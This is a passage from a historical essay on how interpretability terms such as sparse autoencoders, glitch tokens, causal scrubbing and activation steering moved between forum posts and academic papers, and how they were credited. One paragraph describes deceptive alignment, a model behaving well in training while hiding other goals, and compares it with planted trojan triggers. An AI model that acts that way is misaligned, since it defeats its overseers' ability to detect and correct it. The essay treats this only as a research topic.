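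The team used three terms more or less side by side. "Sparse coding" and "sparse dictionary learning" are older names for the general problem of rebuilding data from a few items in a large learned set, and the team cited work on it from 1996. A "sparse autoencoder" is one of the simpler tools for solving it. Forum users then alternated between the terms. The follow-up, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, used "sparse coding" in its title, and so did *Replication: Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*, which repeated the artificial-data experiment. By July 2023, other forum posts had "sparse autoencoders" in their titles.

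*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) kept both the forum's preferred term, "sparse autoencoders", and the older terminology. Its method section is headed "Taking Features out of Superposition with Sparse Dictionary Learning", which is the title of Conjecture's report with the tool, "sparse autoencoders", replaced by the problem it solves, "sparse dictionary learning". The code repository is called "sparse_coding". Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues say that they are building on the report, though they date it 2023 instead of 2022.

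Sharkey supervised the project and is the last author, but the other four authors hadn't written the original report, so the paper was partly a team publishing its own idea and partly a new group taking it over. Neither had much reason to rename the method, because "sparse autoencoder" was already a common machine learning term when it reached the forum.

Anthropic's researchers worked on the same method in parallel and preferred the traditional term, "dictionary learning", although they published on the company's own website, where no referee could insist on it. The paper that went through peer review at ICLR used the forum's term in its title. This is the opposite of what one would expect if conferences generally pushed authors towards older academic names.

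The paper's main contribution was to show that the method is useful on language models. Cunningham and colleagues scored each feature by having GPT-4 describe it from samples of text, then predict from the description how active the feature would be on other samples. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the actual activity. For the first five features in one layer, scores ranged from −0.11 for "actions performed by a subject or object" to 0.57 for a feature involving the number 5. On average, the features scored higher than single neurons and the directions found by older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last.

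A high quality score doesn't guarantee that a feature is something the model learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), researchers trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which can't have learned anything, and got scores broadly similar to those for trained transformers. The name "sparse autoencoder" describes only the tool, so it remains accurate even if some of the features are meaningless.

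Sharkey later estimated that the interim report had saved the field somewhere between 0.1 and 4 months. He regretted mentioning "very weak, tentative evidence" that a small model with 256 numbers per position might hold over 100,000 features, because many readers had taken the figure more seriously than he did. He also pointed out that the penalty on *c* makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong features are. A reader checked this with the simplest possible case. If there is one feature with a true strength of 2, and *α* is 1, the autoencoder has to choose the *x* that minimises:

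(2 − *x*)² + *x*

The best choice is 1.5 rather than 2. The reader had previously thought that this penalty was exactly right for the job.

Cunningham and colleagues (2023) and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) are the same paper. The method has the same name in both versions, but the preprint lists Cunningham first and the ICLR version lists Robert Huben first.

### "SolidGoldMagikarp" and under-trained tokens

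Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that certain words made OpenAI's models behave strangely. They had done the research in the MATS programme. " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space, was a single token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Prompts containing such tokens could produce insults, often aimed at Watkins, or different answers under settings that should have made the model repeat itself exactly. OpenAI seemed to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023.

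The two researchers called these "anomalous tokens". "Glitch tokens" soon became the popular name, and the researchers used it in the title of a follow-up post the same month.

This happens because companies usually choose a language model's vocabulary before training it, using a program that merges letters and word fragments that often occur together in a collection of text. They then train the model, sometimes on rather different text. A name such as SolidGoldMagikarp, the username of a very active Reddit user, can appear often enough in the first collection to become a token but hardly ever in the second. The model then has a vector for the token but has had almost no training on it.

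Land and Bartolo (2024) turned this into a systematic search in *Fishing for Magikarp*, which they presented at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. They worked at Cohere, a company that builds language models, and had no part in the original post.

Their method starts from tokens that the model certainly never saw in training, such as unused placeholders. At every training step, the model learns to give such tokens a low score, and this pushes their vectors in the unembedding matrix in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the vectors of the known unused tokens and compared every other token's vector with this average:

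distance = 1 − cos(angle between the token's vector and the average)

A small distance also suggests that the token had little training. In models with a separate table of input vectors, Land and Bartolo looked for unusually small vectors, since a token's input vector doesn't grow if the token never appears.

"Fishing for Magikarp" took the 2% of tokens that seemed most likely to be under-trained and prompted the model to repeat each one. It counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. To see what testing only the top 2% missed, the paper also tested all 49,575 eligible tokens of OLMo, a model with public training data. The full test confirmed 191 tokens, and the shorter test had found 175 of them by checking only 993. In most models, confirmed tokens made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

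Land and Bartolo note that people commonly say "glitch tokens", citing a 2024 paper by Geiping and colleagues rather than the forum. They instead call a token "untrained" if there is clear evidence that it never occurred in the training data, and "under-trained" otherwise. They give no reason for dropping "glitch", but their measurements track how often a token occurred, across the whole range from rare to very common, so a word that allows for degrees suits their work better.

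The change also affects which tokens the name covers. The forum terms "anomalous" and "glitch" describe how a token behaves, while the paper's term "under-trained" describes the cause. A model can have hundreds of under-trained tokens that nobody has seen cause trouble. SolidGoldMagikarp, one of the forum's glitch tokens, does not count as under-trained in GPT-2, because the model can repeat it well enough to pass the paper's test. It does count in GPT-J and Phi-2, two later models that reused GPT-2's vocabulary but trained on other text.

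Land and Bartolo's paper is the clearest of the four examples of outsiders introducing a new name, and they were open about where the subject came from. They cite Rumbelow and Watkins as earlier work, use the term "glitch tokens" in the abstract, and named both the paper and its code after the Magikarp token. Evidently, they could give the phenomenon a more formal name without giving the paper a formal title. Such a title was also less risky for them than for Turner's team, since nobody could accuse them of overselling their own discovery.

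### Causal scrubbing stayed on the forum

Causal scrubbing never became a conference paper under its own name. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, introduced it in Alignment Forum posts in December 2022. The method tests an explanation of how a network works by changing everything that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and you think it adds the first two, stores the result at a particular place, and then adds the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. You replace the activations at that place with those from a run on other numbers whose first two also add up to 3, such as 0, 3 and 8. If you are right, the network should still output 6.

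This swap alone would also succeed if the network didn't use that place. So you also replace the activations that should be irrelevant under your explanation with activations from runs on randomly chosen inputs. If the network was doing the sum somewhere else, its answers will now get much worse. Redwood measured how much of the network's original performance remained after all these replacements. A low figure means that the explanation has left something out, while a high one is encouraging but isn't proof, because two mistakes in an explanation can cancel out.

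An academic method already did something similar. In 2021, Atticus Geiger and colleagues published a NeurIPS paper that applied "causal abstraction" to neural networks. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model counts as a faithful simplification of a more complicated one. Here the simple model is the two-step sum and the complicated one is the network.

Geiger's test also copies activations from one run into another, but the swap should change the answer. In the same example, you would take the activations at that place from a run on 4, 5 and 6, where they should hold 4 + 5 = 9, and put them into the run on 1, 2 and 3. The network should then answer 9 + 3 = 12. Geiger's group calls this an "interchange intervention".

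| | First two numbers in the other run | What the place should now hold | Predicted answer for 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | | 3 | 6 |
| Causal scrubbing | 0 and 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Interchange intervention | 4 and 5 | 9 | 12 |

Causal scrubbing is closely related to Geiger's method, but it isn't the same method under a forum name. Redwood checks that a network's behaviour stays the same under changes that are irrelevant according to the explanation, while Geiger and colleagues check that the network responds correctly to a relevant change. A researcher could reasonably want both tests. In 2023, forum users published a detailed comparison of the two approaches, which suggests that they didn't see one as a renamed version of the other.

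Redwood's researchers seem to have had the skills to write a paper. Lawrence Chan, the first author of the causal scrubbing posts, had done nearly all the work of making Nanda's grokking research presentable to ICLR. Chan wasn't opposed to publishing either, as the forum post with Hobbhahn showed. Lack of time is a likelier reason, but that is a guess. Some of the ideas did appear in a 2023 preprint by Redwood researchers on "path patching", which tests a narrower kind of explanation.

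In a long theoretical paper, Geiger and colleagues show how to express many interpretability methods, including causal scrubbing, in terms of causal abstraction. They could easily have renamed causal scrubbing to fit their own vocabulary, but they kept its name, as they did for sparse autoencoders and steering. They did change their paper's title, which in the first version, a preprint of January 2023, presented causal abstraction for "faithful model interpretation". When they published the paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, they called causal abstraction a foundation for "mechanistic interpretability" instead, adopting vocabulary that was popular on the forum.

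### The cases side by side

These four cases were chosen because they are among the best documented, so they can't be used to estimate how often forum names change. If someone renamed a method without mentioning the forum, the change would be much harder to find. The table also hides some differences. For example, "phase changes" and "progress measures" are two themes of the same research, while "glitch tokens" and "under-trained tokens" are rival names for roughly the same thing.

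| Forum term | Paper term | Who changed it | Stated reason | Does the paper cite the post? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase changes, as the main theme of the grokking research | Progress measures | The post's two authors and three new ones, at Steinhardt's suggestion | None for the switch, though the authors explain why progress measures are useful | No |
| Sparse autoencoders, also sparse coding | Sparse autoencoders, also sparse dictionary learning | Nobody; Sharkey worked on both the post and the paper | None needed | Yes |
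| Anomalous tokens, later glitch tokens | Under-trained or untrained tokens | Two outsiders at Cohere | None, though they define the new terms precisely | Yes |
| Causal scrubbing | Causal scrubbing, as one method within causal abstraction | Nobody; Geiger and colleagues were outsiders | None needed | Yes |

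## Were forum researchers renaming ideas that academics already had?

Causal scrubbing resembled an academic method without copying it. Some academics thought that other forum research was less original. In May 2023, two of them commented on the GPT-2-XL post, questioning whether activation addition was new.

### The argument under the GPT-2-XL post

Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, asked whether posts like this one could have fuller related-work sections. He had looked for a particular paper on a method called task arithmetic and eventually found one sentence about it in a footnote. Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, replied that he had counted around ten related works, as many as Hendrycks had asked for, and that a footnote was a perfectly good place for a citation.

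Some of this was a misunderstanding. A break in the post's formatting had led Hendrycks to think that the literature review ended after two papers, and he accepted the correction when another reader explained it. But he still wanted the team to compare its method with task arithmetic, preferably by experiment, since both change a model's behaviour by subtracting and adding vectors. Kwa had called activation addition the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment. Hendrycks asked the forum how good it was at noticing progress made elsewhere, if academics with no special interest in existential risk had published a similar idea five months earlier.

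Habryka looked up one of Hendrycks's own papers and found that its related-work section was basically a list, with perhaps half a sentence on each entry. Hendrycks answered that he preferred to work on subjects before they became popular, so he often had no closely related work to discuss. When there was some, he said, he compared the methods at length.

Jacob Steinhardt, who had supplied the "progress measure" theme for the grokking paper, then took Hendrycks's side in a comment under the username jsteinhardt. He worked on the assumption that the post described basically the same thing as the task arithmetic paper, and a paragraph Turner's team had since added about it hadn't changed his mind. He was more worried about the forum than about the post. He thought other experts had seen the same problem and given up commenting, largely because of responses like those Hendrycks was getting.

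Turner replied that the two methods were very different. Task arithmetic changes a model's weights and requires finetuning, while his team changed activations as the model ran. He added that the review cited 14 papers, and that he had written it with Steinhardt's earlier criticism of LessWrong in mind. Steinhardt had complained that most posts there on AI don't cite earlier work or explain how they relate to it. He said a reader who recognises the idea can't tell whether the author has something to add, is trying to explain it better, or is unknowingly reinventing it, and that he usually stopped reading at that point.

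Steinhardt then wrote a longer and friendlier reply. He called the write-up more thorough than nearly everything else on LessWrong and agreed that the team had cited most of the relevant branches of research. But he still thought they had "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a use they cared about, and he saw edits to the activations of image models as the closest precedents. He objected to the post calling activation additions a "new way" of interacting with language models, because he thought this had misled readers such as Kwa. Turner thanked him and said the comment would probably improve the paper.

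Other readers contributed references too. A doctoral student in Chicago pointed to a paper from their own laboratory on similar arithmetic in image generators, which also worked out when it should work. Another reader had written a 2022 language-processing paper that used a "type vector" to indicate to a model what kind of answer was needed. One forum member compared a LessWrong post to a journal submission and its comments to referees' reports. The comparison fits quite well here, since Turner revised the review several times, although people who read the post on its first day had no such comments to warn them.

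Turner's team already knew about the task arithmetic paper. They had mentioned it in their first maze post, in March, as a "dual" version of their technique that seemed complementary.

### What task arithmetic does

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) start with an ordinary pretrained model and finetune a copy of it on some task. They then subtract the old weights from the new ones. The result, the "task vector" *τ*, has one number for every weight in the model:

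*τ* = *θ*(finetuned) − *θ*(pretrained)

*θ*(new) = *θ* + *λτ*

Here *θ* is the full list of weights and *λ* sets how strongly *τ* is applied. Adding *τ* to the pretrained model with *λ* = 1 gives the finetuned model. The method becomes useful when people subtract the vector or combine several.

To make GPT-2 Large less abusive, Ilharco and colleagues first finetuned it on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic text in its output from 4.8% to 57%. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which lowered the share to 0.8%. Perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Finetuning on polite comments lowered the toxic share to 1.8%, and a random vector of the same size had no effect. They also tried training the model directly to be bad at predicting toxic comments. This removed all the toxic text, but perplexity rose above ten billion,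 so the model could no longer write coherent text.

The vectors can also be added together. With two image-recognition tasks, a single model with both vectors kept 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. The researchers even made analogies. They wanted a model to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without giving it any labelled Yelp reviews, so they used labelled Amazon reviews and unlabelled text from both sites:

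Yelp sentiment = Amazon sentiment + (Yelp text − Amazon text)

For the smallest model, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% for finetuning on labelled Yelp reviews.

Arithmetic on meanings predates both task vectors and steering vectors. The sum has the same form as a well-known result from 2013, when researchers working on word2vec, a method for turning words into vectors, found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Saphra and Wiegreffe see the influence of this tradition in both methods, and the GPT-2-XL post also mentioned it.

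Ilharco and colleagues also claimed novelty, presenting task arithmetic as "a new paradigm for steering the behavior of neural networks". A commenter on the GPT-2-XL post pointed out that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion had been adding and subtracting weights since October 2022, two months before the paper. Hendrycks replied that researchers usually date an idea from the first full paper on arXiv, and that any other rule would encourage people to rush out snippets instead of doing careful work. The rule is a sensible way to discourage haste, but it means a forum post can never count as the first source of an idea.

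### How different are the two methods?

A connection in a network might multiply its input by a weight of 2. Finetuning might raise the weight to 2.5, while steering would keep the weight at 2 and add a fixed amount, say 1, to the result.

| | Output for an input of 4 | Output for an input of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 0 |
| Weight raised to 2.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 added to the output | 9 | 1 |

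The effect of the new weight depends on the input, while the added number is the same every time. For a whole layer with weights *W* and input *x*, where Δ is the layer's share of the task vector and *v* is a steering vector:

task arithmetic: (*W* + *λ*Δ)*x* = *Wx* + *λ*Δ*x*

steering: *Wx* + *cv*

A task vector can therefore change a layer's output differently for different inputs, whereas a single steering vector makes the same change for every input at the point where it's added. Its effect on later layers may still depend on the text.

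The boundary between steering activations and editing weights is less sharp than this suggests. Most of GPT-2's layers have biases, fixed numbers that they add to their output whatever the input, and these count among the model's weights. Adding the same steering vector at every position gives exactly the same result as adding it to the previous layer's bias. Activation addition usually changes only the first few positions, so it isn't quite equivalent to a weight edit, but some closely related methods are.

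Turner's team also stressed that it needed no optimisation. Steinhardt thought this mattered less than it seemed, because taking a simple average is more or less the same as one step of gradient descent. For a basic classifier, that is literally true. Suppose you want to tell "Love" from "Hate" by taking a weighted sum of the activations, and you start with all the weights *w* at zero. With the usual (logistic) measure of error and a step size of *η*, one step of training gives:

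*w* = (*η*/2) × (*h*₊ − *h*₋)

This is the team's steering vector multiplied by a constant. Further steps would change the vector's direction, especially with more examples, so "without optimisation" partly means stopping after the first step.

A steering vector takes much less work to make than a task vector because it requires two short prompts rather than a dataset and a full finetuning run. One commenter put the difference at orders of magnitude. A user can also try a steering vector and drop it a minute later if they dislike the result. Turner argued that finetuning had years of research behind it, while people had barely begun to explore steering vectors.

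He was less certain which would turn out better. At worst, he thought, activation additions would make only superficial changes of style, and task vectors would probably matter more. At best, activation additions would switch a model's priorities on and off while it ran. An advantage of task vectors, he said, is that if you can't train a model to be more honest, you may still be able to train it to be less honest and subtract the difference, much as Ilharco and colleagues did with toxicity.

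Nobody in the discussion could say which method worked better, because nobody had compared them. In the later paper by Turner's team, steering reduced toxicity on a standard set of prompts by a fifth. Ilharco and colleagues had reduced the share of toxic outputs by five-sixths, but they used a different model, prompts and automatic judge, so the two figures are little help in comparing the methods. Even the commenter who defended the method's originality thought it sensible for a referee to request a direct comparison.

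Turner was right that his team hadn't simply renamed task arithmetic, though the two methods belong to one family, as Steinhardt said. Turner and colleagues list as their first contribution the finding that adding activations works well in language models even though nobody trained them for it. That claim is easier to defend than the claim that the method is a "new way" of interacting with the models. Later researchers have tended to group the methods as Steinhardt did. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes Rimsky and colleagues' contrastive method, then immediately describes task vectors as steering vectors in "weight space".

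### Casper's broader charge

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, had made a more general accusation earlier in 2023. In a series of forum posts on interpretability for engineers, he argued that the AI safety interpretability community had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of research. He had often heard its members tell junior researchers to start projects rather than spend much time on the literature. A survey Casper co-wrote divided research on the insides of neural networks into 21 topics, and the safety community had done a significant part of the work in only four of them.

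Casper's most detailed example was about neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Academics had long described the representations in networks with such neurons as "entangled", a usage he traced to a 2012 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Chris Olah's group, which later moved to Anthropic, called the neurons "polysemantic" and used "superposition" for a network's ability to represent more features than it has neurons. Casper found close versions of both terms in a 2016 paper on words with several meanings, and two more names for related ideas in papers from 1989 and 2019. He thought Olah's group knew about entanglement but had barely engaged with it in 2017 and 2020. He found the discussion of earlier work in one of the group's 2022 papers much more thorough.

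Entanglement and superposition have slightly different meanings. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents "cat" as (0.7, 0.7) and "car" as (0.7, −0.7). Each neuron responds to both, so the features are entangled. But the directions are at right angles, so rotating them by 45 degrees gives one neuron for cats and another for cars.

Now suppose the same two neurons also have to represent "hat". The network can at best spread the three directions evenly around a circle:

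cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), hat = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only a cat is present, checking for a car gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5 instead of zero. No rotation can remove this interference, because three directions can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions. The interference does little harm if cats, cars and hats rarely appear together. Superposition is therefore one possible cause of entanglement, and it needs a different remedy. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to look for more features than there are neurons. "Polysemantic" is closer to a plain renaming, since it describes entanglement at the level of a single neuron.

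Casper's own definitions fit this. On the podcast AXRP, he told host Daniel Filan that superposition involves concepts whose directions are not all at right angles, while entanglement covers any case where neurons and concepts don't match one to one. He was also milder than in the post, and said that renaming wasn't bad in itself. Turing machines and lambda calculus turned out to be equivalent descriptions of computation, and computer scientists arguably learned more from having both. Casper was bothered that two groups could work on the same problem and never read each other's work.

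Filan pressed him on whether this had happened. In the post, Casper had criticised another Anthropic paper, on "softmax linear units", which make the neurons in a layer compete so that fewer of them respond at once. The idea was old, and AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had already used a form of it. Casper wrote that the paper engaged very little with such earlier work and made its technique seem more novel than it was. Filan pointed out that the paper uses the established term, "lateral inhibition", so the researchers hadn't obviously reinvented anything. Casper agreed that they probably knew about the earlier work, and said the problem lay more with the wider community, which would hear a lot about this technique and too little about the alternatives. This charge is weaker than the one in the post, and more believable. It also puts less blame on the researchers, because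 they can't control whether people read the earlier work they cite.

### Objections from forum readers

Many forum users welcomed Casper's post, but some thought he had applied the charge of renaming too broadly. He had argued, for example, that reverse engineering a network amounts to writing a program that explains it, so the field needs something much like "program synthesis", the automatic writing of programs. Computer scientists have studied that problem for decades and know that their methods scale badly. One commenter thought the connection was possible but far from obvious, and that calling it a case of reinventing or renaming was "far too strong". This seems right, since Casper had found a literature that the community might benefit from reading, but nobody had renamed program synthesis.

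The same applies to Casper's comparison of deceptive alignment with trojans. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training while hiding other goals, and a trojan is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model. Casper said that detecting one is almost the same technical problem as detecting the other. A reader objected that trojans change a model's behaviour suddenly and distinctly, whereas deception depends on how the model reasons and may not show up so clearly.

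Another reader strongly downvoted the post because they thought that reframing an idea was valuable in itself and that Casper had attacked a weak version of the case for it. Casper asked for a stronger version, and the history of the logit lens provides one. "Probing by output layer" and the logit lens are nearly the same calculation, but nostalgebraist's description of a model's guess improving from layer to layer gave people a reason to use it.

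One commenter made the same charge about "finite factored sets", a theory of causality from the forum, saying academics were already studying the subject as "causal representation learning". Another person followed the commenter's link and couldn't find the forum's theory there. The first commenter then explained that the claim was only that academics were asking the same question, not that they had already given the same answer. Several of Casper's examples would benefit from the same clarification.

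### Contrast-consistent search

Casper's complaint about "contrast-consistent search" was more specific. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the method in a 2022 paper on finding out what a language model takes to be true, even when it says something else. They turn a question into two opposite statements, such as "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals", and record the model's activations for each. They then train a probe to give each statement a probability of being true, *p*₊ and *p*₋, by minimising:

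loss = (*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to one, as they should for opposites. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.04. A probe that always answered 0.5 would make the first term zero but the second 0.25, so training pushes the probe away from that answer.

Casper considered the approach promising but would have called it "contrastive probing". He noted that the paper uses the word "probe" but doesn't engage with the literature on probing, even though other researchers had already trained probes without labels. He also disputed the word "unsupervised". The statements aren't labeled as true or false, but someone has to supply pairs of one true and one false statement. Machine learning researchers usually call this "self-supervised".

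The name "contrastive probing" would have made it immediately clear to academics what kind of method this was, but it would have left out the consistency condition, the method's most distinctive part. Burns and colleagues therefore had some reason to want their own name, but no reason to omit the earlier work. Their paper also wasn't the work of forum amateurs who had never learned to cite, since Steinhardt co-wrote it.

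### Two communities and one technique

Saphra and Wiegreffe explain that capable researchers overlooked so much earlier work because they came to language models from computer vision. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when his group studied image networks. The dominant methods in that field highlighted the pixels that had most influenced a decision, and many researchers had begun to doubt them. Tracing how neurons work together was a real departure from those methods. In 2021 the group switched to language models, where academics had been examining neurons, attention and internal representations since about 2016. Some of those academics thought the group's work repeated existing research.

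Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022. Even a careful newcomer could finish one without learning that the earlier research existed.

Activation patching is their clearest case of misplaced credit. Like Geiger's test of causal abstraction, it involves copying activations from one run of a model into another. If copying activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" makes the model output "Paris", those activations probably carry the information about the tower. In his popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda credited the technique to ROME, a paper from that year on editing facts in language models. Two groups, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Nanda also counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but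 didn't count the paper he credited with it, so it is hard to believe that the label referred to a method.

Academics had added to the confusion by giving the technique several names of their own. Vig's group used "causal mediation analysis", Geiger's used "interchange interventions" and the ROME paper used "causal tracing". The methods aren't identical, since ROME damages a prompt with random noise and then restores parts of the original run, but the central operation is the same. Yonatan Belinkov, a language-processing researcher at the Technion in Israel, co-wrote both Vig's paper and the ROME paper, so the guide moved some of the credit from one of Belinkov's papers to another.

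Belinkov later made one of the best-known complaints about missing citations. When Zou and colleagues published their paper on representation engineering in October 2023, Belinkov welcomed it on Twitter as important work but said that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the omissions included direct precedents and better baselines. Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, had told Turner's team five months earlier that a related-work section helps readers judge whether something is new.

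Other academics were blunter, such as Jacob Andreas of MIT, who wrote that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Posts like these show that some academics were irritated, but not how often people missed earlier work, and Saphra and Wiegreffe were themselves among those who felt overlooked. Still, Belinkov's complaint shows that this also happened outside the forums. Hendrycks's own paper fell short by the standards of language processing, although he had held a forum post to the standards of machine learning.

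Overlooking the older literature could delay useful tests. Between 2018 and 2019, language-processing researchers discovered that many of their probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, so they adopted stricter controls. Researchers who knew of these findings would have had good reason to test sparse autoencoders on an untrained network from the start, but that test was published only in 2025, more than two years after Conjecture's report.

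### Where the new names came from

We can't tell why someone used a new term just from knowing that an older one existed. They may never have seen the old term, their method may have been different, or they may have been writing for people who wouldn't have recognised it.

| New term | Older terms | Did the researchers know the earlier work? | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | Task arithmetic; edits to image models' activations | Yes, and they cited it | It changes a language model's activations and needs only two prompts |
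| Polysemantic neuron | Entangled representation | Apparently, though they hardly discussed it at first | It describes one neuron rather than a whole representation |
| Superposition | Entangled representation | The same | There are more features than neurons |
| Contrast-consistent search | Probing | They called it a probe but, according to Casper, didn't discuss probing research | The probe's answers to opposite statements must be consistent |
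| Activation patching | Causal mediation analysis; interchange intervention | Nanda's guide credited a later paper | Very little |

Ignorance of earlier academic work explains the case of activation patching better than the others, but even there it mainly explains the wrong attribution. The table is a poor guide to how common this ignorance was, because critics tend to pick famous methods, which came from researchers who were better read than most. An obscure forum post that repeated a 2017 paper would probably have drawn no complaint.

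Technical differences explain more of the new names than the critics acknowledged. "Activation addition" and "superposition" each conveyed something that the older term didn't. But a paper with a different idea should also describe earlier work adequately. Even if Hendrycks was wrong about the similarity to task arithmetic, he could still have been right to ask for more than a footnote, because the footnote didn't give him enough detail to judge.

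The audience's influence on the choice of names is harder to assess because authors seldom mention it. Olah's group published web articles for readers who wanted to see inside a network, and "polysemantic" suits those readers better than a term from representation learning theory. A new vocabulary also makes its users easier to recognise. Andreas said in 2024 that the distinction between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to depend mainly on "the authors' social network". If so, the different names could keep the communities apart even after both had read the same papers.

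### Has the divide narrowed?

Saphra and Wiegreffe already saw signs of this in 2024. Researchers from natural language processing were speaking at mechanistic interpretability meetings, and some researchers with ties to the newer community were promoting tools from linguistics. But forum researchers who had begun submitting to conferences still mostly avoided the tracks for natural language processing, where reviewers would have known the earlier work best.

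After years of complaints that newcomers were renaming old ideas, academics also began to call their own research "mechanistic", the newcomers' term. Saphra and Wiegreffe give some unflattering reasons for this, including free pizza, interest from students, and millions in grants from charities.

In their 2025 review, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka are more optimistic, saying that the clash led to a productive dialogue in which both sides re-examined and combined their methods. Probing, which academics had used for years before the newcomers adopted it, now often counts as a mechanistic method. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also admit that the label remains blurred and that many academics still don't use it. Much of their historical account follows Saphra and Wiegreffe, so it isn't really independent evidence about the quarrel, but it shows that researchers outside both camps knew the story.

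Better evidence comes from *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), who come from both communities and include Saphra and Mor Geva. They write that scattered groups "increasingly converged" under the name "mechanistic interpretability", and they trace its history back to work from the 1980s, long before anyone used the term. They also draw the sort of connections Casper had asked for. They say that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of research into sparse coding, and they compare the search for circuits in language models with attempts in the early 1990s to extract simple step-by-step machines from recurrent networks, an older kind of language model.

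However, the newer terms have largely replaced the older ones. The survey's section headings use "polysemanticity" and "the superposition hypothesis" rather than "entanglement". Casper had credited "entanglement" to a 2012 paper by Yoshua Bengio, who is one of the survey's senior advisers.

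## Who gets the credit in later papers?

Academics such as Yonatan Belinkov complained that newcomers to interpretability weren't citing them. Forum authors might have a similar complaint about the people who now use their methods. Nineteen works, all but one from 2025 or 2026, give some idea of whether that complaint would be fair. The sample is small and hand-picked, so it shows different ways authors give credit but not how common each is.

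### The logit lens

For the logit lens, most of these authors cite nostalgebraist's 2020 post. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, used the method to see how GPT-2 finds an answer in a long text, and describes it as "first introduced by nostalgebraist". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how models count characters, cites the same post, as do *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) and the survey by Barez and colleagues. Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, cites Geva's and Belrose's groups for the general observation that one can often read predictions from early layers, but cites nostalgebraist for the logit lens itself. None of them cited the tuned lens paper instead of the post, though it would have been a more conventional reference.

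Other works link to the post without naming its author. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length text, gives only the LessWrong address, in a footnote, as the method's source. In *Lenses*, a text for a university course, Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) link to "an anonymous blog post", though on the same page they credit the tuned lens to Belrose by name. The post was signed "nostalgebraist", a pseudonym that readers can follow from one piece of work to the next, so "anonymous" isn't quite right. Goswami and Bompilwar also call the post the first attempt to interpret the inside of a GPT-like model, which is generous because academics had been studying the insides of language models for years.

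In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues present their Jacobian lens as "a principled refinement of the logit lens" and credit the tuned lens with the idea of a separate correction for each layer. They name both methods in their prose but not the people who invented them, although a few lines later they name Dar's group for work on weights.

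*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026), about models that process speech, has a section headed "Logit lens" with no reference for the method. The omission could be careless, or the term could have become ordinary vocabulary like "softmax", which hardly anyone cites a source for.

Citing only the post can pass on a mistake. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the lens as revealing the "current belief of the model" at each layer, which is close to what nostalgebraist wrote in 2020. Belrose's group had argued against that reading in 2023. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), on how models choose between writing systems, also cites nostalgebraist for the method but warns that the readouts can be badly calibrated in early layers. It uses only the last ten layers and doesn't treat the results as causal evidence.

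### Steering

Authors who write about steering have more sources to choose from. Some develop new versions of the method, as in *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) is a thesis on why the vectors sometimes fail, and *Steering Awareness* (2025) is about whether a model can detect when it is being steered. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) transfers steering from one model to another, while *From Weights to Activations* (2026) treats it as an alternative to finetuning. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared many methods on the same tests and found that ordinary prompting controlled the models better than any kind of steering.

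In the table, "Turner" refers to the ActAdd paper, "Rimsky" to the Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) paper, "Zou" to the representation engineering paper, and "Subramani" to the 2022 paper with "steering vectors" in its title.

| Work | Year | Whom it credits for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | Zou, Turner, Rimsky and others; an appendix begins the history in language processing with Subramani and cites two forum posts on mazes |
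| *In-Distribution Steering* | 2025 | Rimsky for the definition of activation steering; Turner and Rimsky for moving activations in a chosen direction |
| *Steering Awareness* | 2025 | Rimsky for computing the vectors; Zou for where to add them |
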